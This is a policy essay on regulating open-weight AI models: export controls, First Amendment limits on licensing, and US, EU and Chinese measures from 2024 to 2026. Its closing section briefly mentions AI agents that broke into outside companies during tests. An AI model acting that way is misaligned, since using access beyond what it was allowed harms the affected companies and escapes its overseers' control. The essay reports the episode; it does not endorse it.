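US export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to foreign countries or people, but they mostly exclude what is already public. Stout notes that this exclusion generally covers freely published software. The regulations treat software as published once anyone can get it, for instance from a public website, without restrictions on passing it on. A developer who posts weights for everyone therefore removes them from the controls without breaking the rules. The January 2025 rule kept this exclusion while controlling some closed models' weights, a combination that a LessWrong post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, regards as self-defeating.

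Other trade powers have similar gaps. The Commerce Department can put a foreign developer on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to that company, but as Stout points out, an American can still download the company's model. The law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

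The government briefly had more success with closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets it notify a company that particular exports need a licence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains that it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that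 the controls were hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

With a closed model, officials at least had one company to write to. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is somewhat more hopeful and thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips and large cloud services are plausible chokepoints because a few firms supply them. Stout is sceptical even there, and describes the chip controls as an expensive way to delay Chinese firms that has pushed them towards domestic suppliers.

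### What about models from other countries?

Customers can switch quickly to foreign models that an American bar would not reach. The day after the June controls on Anthropic, Z.ai released an open model. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers to take control of their fate with open models. An article in Lawfare treats the foreign announcements as deliberate responses to American policy. The controls applied to closed models, so they provide only indirect evidence about a bar on open ones. But a piece in Just Security predicted that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would leave governments, universities and start-ups around the world building on Chinese models.

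If American developers were ahead, a bar could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability for roughly as long as it took a foreign developer to catch up and publish its own model. To do more, it would need China's agreement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* makes the same point about plans to slow AI progress generally, since Chinese companies already build models near the frontier.

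MacCarthy suggests that the United States and China cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and keep the agenda narrow and technical. He would also make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, to give China a reason to join. To bar publication, the two governments would also need compatible tests, a shared definition of failure, a rule that models be tested before upload, and a commitment to make their hosting sites remove models that fail. Neither would have to stop building closed models, so they would be giving up less than under a pause. Breaches would be easy to spot because the weights would be posted publicly. But by the time one government noticed a breach, the weights would already have spread widely, and the other government could blame a leak.

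### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and they presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

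A conditional bar looks like prior restraint, since nobody may publish until an official agrees. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute raised this objection to the 2024 model bill, which he called "abjectly unconstitutional". Mowshowitz replied that Cato could be relied on to say so, and wished for a critic who would distinguish bills that courts would plainly reject from those that are merely doubtful. That is a fair complaint about Duffield's tone, but it doesn't answer his objection. The bill does take the form of a prior restraint, and whether that makes it unconstitutional depends on whether weights are speech.

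The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to communicate ideas. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint and gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review. The full court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed the rules.

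Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do as well as what it expresses, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

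People cannot read model weights as they can source code. On this ground, Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Another Lawfare article disagrees, describing language models as models of expressive activity that have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves, though it concedes that the point is contestable.

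Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about the weights themselves. A developer who posts them is mostly giving people a tool, and people can learn the developer's ideas from the accompanying research paper, which the First Amendment plainly protects. But a court might also consider what users say with the model, or researchers' interest in studying it.

If judges saw a bar as a restriction on what weights express, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. If they thought it was aimed at what weights do, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that restrictions on sharing dangerous weights would survive,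 because courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what code does, even when it is source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

A dangerous-capability threshold would be easier to defend under either test than a compute threshold, because the government could point to evidence about the particular model. A compute threshold would also cover large models that had shown no sign of danger.

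### What safeguards would a licensing law need?

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a law without those protections years later if it decided that weights are speech.

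The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected, and the exhibitor must be able to get a prompt court ruling. The Court later required less of permit systems that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large park events, it required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow court review.

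The 2024 model bill would do reasonably well on speed and access to the courts, because it set a 60-day limit and allowed appeals. It would do badly on standards, because it set no passing score and let the judges consider an applicant's reputation, which is the kind of discretion that troubled the majority in *Bernstein*. It also left the developer to show that release was safe, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to show that it was dangerous. Who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases, because a capability test can prove little either way.

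Congress could fix much of this by publishing the tests and the passing score in advance, dropping reputation from the criteria, and making the agency justify each refusal to a judge within a fixed time. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, so the government might prefer to act through export law. But *Bernstein* and *Junger* were challenges to export rules, and judges who usually defer to the government on national security took the programmers' speech claims seriously.

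## How have these proposals fared in law and policy?

No American court has ruled on a bar on open-weight release, because no American government has tried to enforce one. But since 2024, officials and legislators in the United States, Europe and China have produced several measures that affect open release. In the table, a measure "conditioned" release if developers had to meet a requirement before or when they published weights.

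| Date | Measure | Treatment of open release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | US Commerce Department report | Advised against restrictions for now | Never led to any |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Conditioned | Governor vetoed it |
| January 2025 | US export rule on AI | Exempted | Department withdrew it in May 2025 |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Encouraged | Policy, not law |
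| August 2025 | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Conditioned above 10^25 FLOP | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| September 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Conditioned | Congress has not passed it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Conditioned on disclosure only | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Barred releases with unreasonable risk, in the text legislators passed | Governor signed it after agreeing amendments |
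| August 2026 | White House review framework | Reportedly exempted US open models | Unpublished |
| October 2026 | China's draft export catalogue | Conditioned, mostly on an automatic licence | Consultation closed in November |

### Why did SB 1047 fail?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked what the government should do about models whose weights are widely available, and the Commerce Department responded with a report in July 2024. The department found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government collect evidence, choose indicators of danger, and restrict releases only if the indicators were met. The proposal was cautious about regulation, but it let developers keep publishing models whose danger nobody had measured. The department left the choice of indicators for later, and President Trump revoked Biden's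 order on his first day back in office.

California came closer to a conditional bar when its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost over $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model, open or closed, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

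Open developers objected to the shutdown duty because they could not shut down copies held by other people. Wiener narrowed it to copies the developer controlled. The duty over modified copies was harder to fix. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified version unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. That is about 80% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so a developer would have had to plan for nearly every misuse of the published file. Supporters correctly replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But courts would have had to decide what reasonable care means for a file anyone can alter, and a cautious company might not have wanted to be the test case.

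Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. His reasons had little to do with open weights.

### What did the 2025 measures require?

The US government moved further from restricting open-weight release in 2025. The January export rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang (2026) found in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nothing had replaced it.

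In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open release. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they might become global standards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises governments for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. The plan did ask the government's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it didn't make release conditional on the results.

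Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of deployment covers open release, since it includes releasing a system, or otherwise giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. But the developer would only have to take part and hand over what the department requests, which may include the weights. The bill sets no score that the model must reach, so a developer could apparently publish a model that did badly, at least until Congress adopted the permanent rules that the department was supposed to propose.

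Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it relies on disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may release weights regardless of its test results, provided it reports honestly and follows its own framework.

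New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the prohibition clearly covered open-weight release. A developer would be responsible for harm caused by a third party only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Open developers might have struggled to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because people routinely remove safeguards from published models.

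The text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, well before distillation became a diplomatic dispute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's disclosure law. The passed text is therefore better evidence of what legislators were willing to prohibit than of New York's current law.

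All three of these American texts set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below that level, so even the texts' disclosure and testing duties would not cover many models near the frontier.

### What can the European Union do?

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can contest this. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model exceeds that threshold. If it does, they must also notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the threshold amount of compute.

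None of this requires developers to get permission before publishing a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So in principle it could stop an open release. Its best chance would be before the upload, since a recall would not reach downloaded copies. The Act applies to foreign developers who put models on the European market, but a fine is a weaker threat to a company with no assets or customers there.

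### How did Kimi K3 change the debate?

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for coding websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July. By then the White House had accused the company of distillation, and Cheung and Wang report that discussion in Washington had turned to banning open models by country of origin, or at least labelling them.

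The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Such sanctions would punish a developer for how it obtained a capability, regardless of how dangerous the weights were.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with the letter of 24 July, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its closed models from competition.

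Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his own from competition, but argued that banning Chinese open models would do little to stop the people he feared, because they were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic also warned that the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese military, which no rule on publication would prevent. Amodei asked for mandatory testing of capable models, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

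The testing proposal sets the same requirement for open and closed models, but it could be much harder on open developers. A closed developer can respond to a dangerous result with filters and monitoring, while an open one would need to remove the dangerous ability from the model. The rule is a conditional bar for open models if failing the test blocks release, but it is closer to SB 53 if developers only have to take the test and report the result.

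### Where does American policy stand now?

The administration began with voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for the government to examine certain models before release, and officials showed companies the details on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the review would not apply to open models, citing three people who knew the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, said the exemption was for models from American companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relayed American press reports, an exempt model could still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

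If these reports are right, officials would examine the models that developers can still withdraw and skip the ones they can't. A capability threshold would already exclude weak models without exempting strong ones whose weights are public, which weakens the defence that open models have been less capable than the best closed ones. The framework's text might clarify which models it covers, but the White House had not released it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that this was unclear.

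The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, added more voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how the companies manage risk and don't prevent them from publishing weights. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still set different rules for open releases.

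In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits, but would not need government approval before release. The summary describes no special rule for open-weight models. The draft would also override state conditions on the release of frontier models for three years, so no state could revive New York's original prohibition during that time.

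Some proposals now aim to produce more open models. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting it only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation resembles the one in a conditional bar, but a developer whose model passes would have to publish it. This would create some pressure to pass models, because a failed evaluation would disrupt the schedule.

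### Has China restricted open releases?

China still allows its companies to publish weights, but it is building a system that could stop them. In July, its commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options included a ban on public release, according to The Wire China. Days later, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and stronger controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

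Chinese scholars have proposed bars on open release much like the Western ones. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested requiring only registration for basic open models, security assessments for frontier ones, and in principle no publication of technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would prohibit publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The vulnerability criterion might cover most strong coding models. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models this large changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, too many for hobbyists but not for a well-funded criminal group.

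On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simplified licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the ministry as calling these licences automatic, approved more or less on filing. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, but running the model in China to answer foreign users' requests would not.

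The draft would prohibit some exports entirely, including technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, which Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions. The first prohibition would amount to a dangerous-capability bar if officials applied it to general models that happen to write malware well, rather than only to specialised tools.

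Analysts mostly read the draft as a warning. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear it could shut off releases but was not doing so. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security saw a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had predicted before the draft that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued final rules by early December. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, so officials are already learning what companies want to send abroad.

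### Why did outright bars lose ground?

Competition with China probably weakened the case for an American bar the most, because a bar would have left Chinese models available. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. National security also became an argument for openness. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* examined how regulation of commercial AI might affect defence production.

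The industry's positions also mattered. SB 1047 divided AI companies, but by the end of July 2026 Google and OpenAI had sided with the open-weight developers and even Anthropic rejected a ban, so a legislator who proposed one would have had no major developer as an ally. Disclosure and testing requirements won support more easily because large developers already published safety policies and tested their models. These requirements also let legislators act without first deciding whether open models were too dangerous to release, a question the Commerce Department had been unable to settle in 2024.

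The most visible episodes of 2026 also involved closed models, including the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the agents that broke into outside companies during tests. These episodes made it difficult to argue that publishing weights was the main thing to control. A serious attack traced to an open model could quickly change that, and governments now have more of the means they would need to respond. The Commission can order a model off the market, and China's ministry is preparing to license releases.
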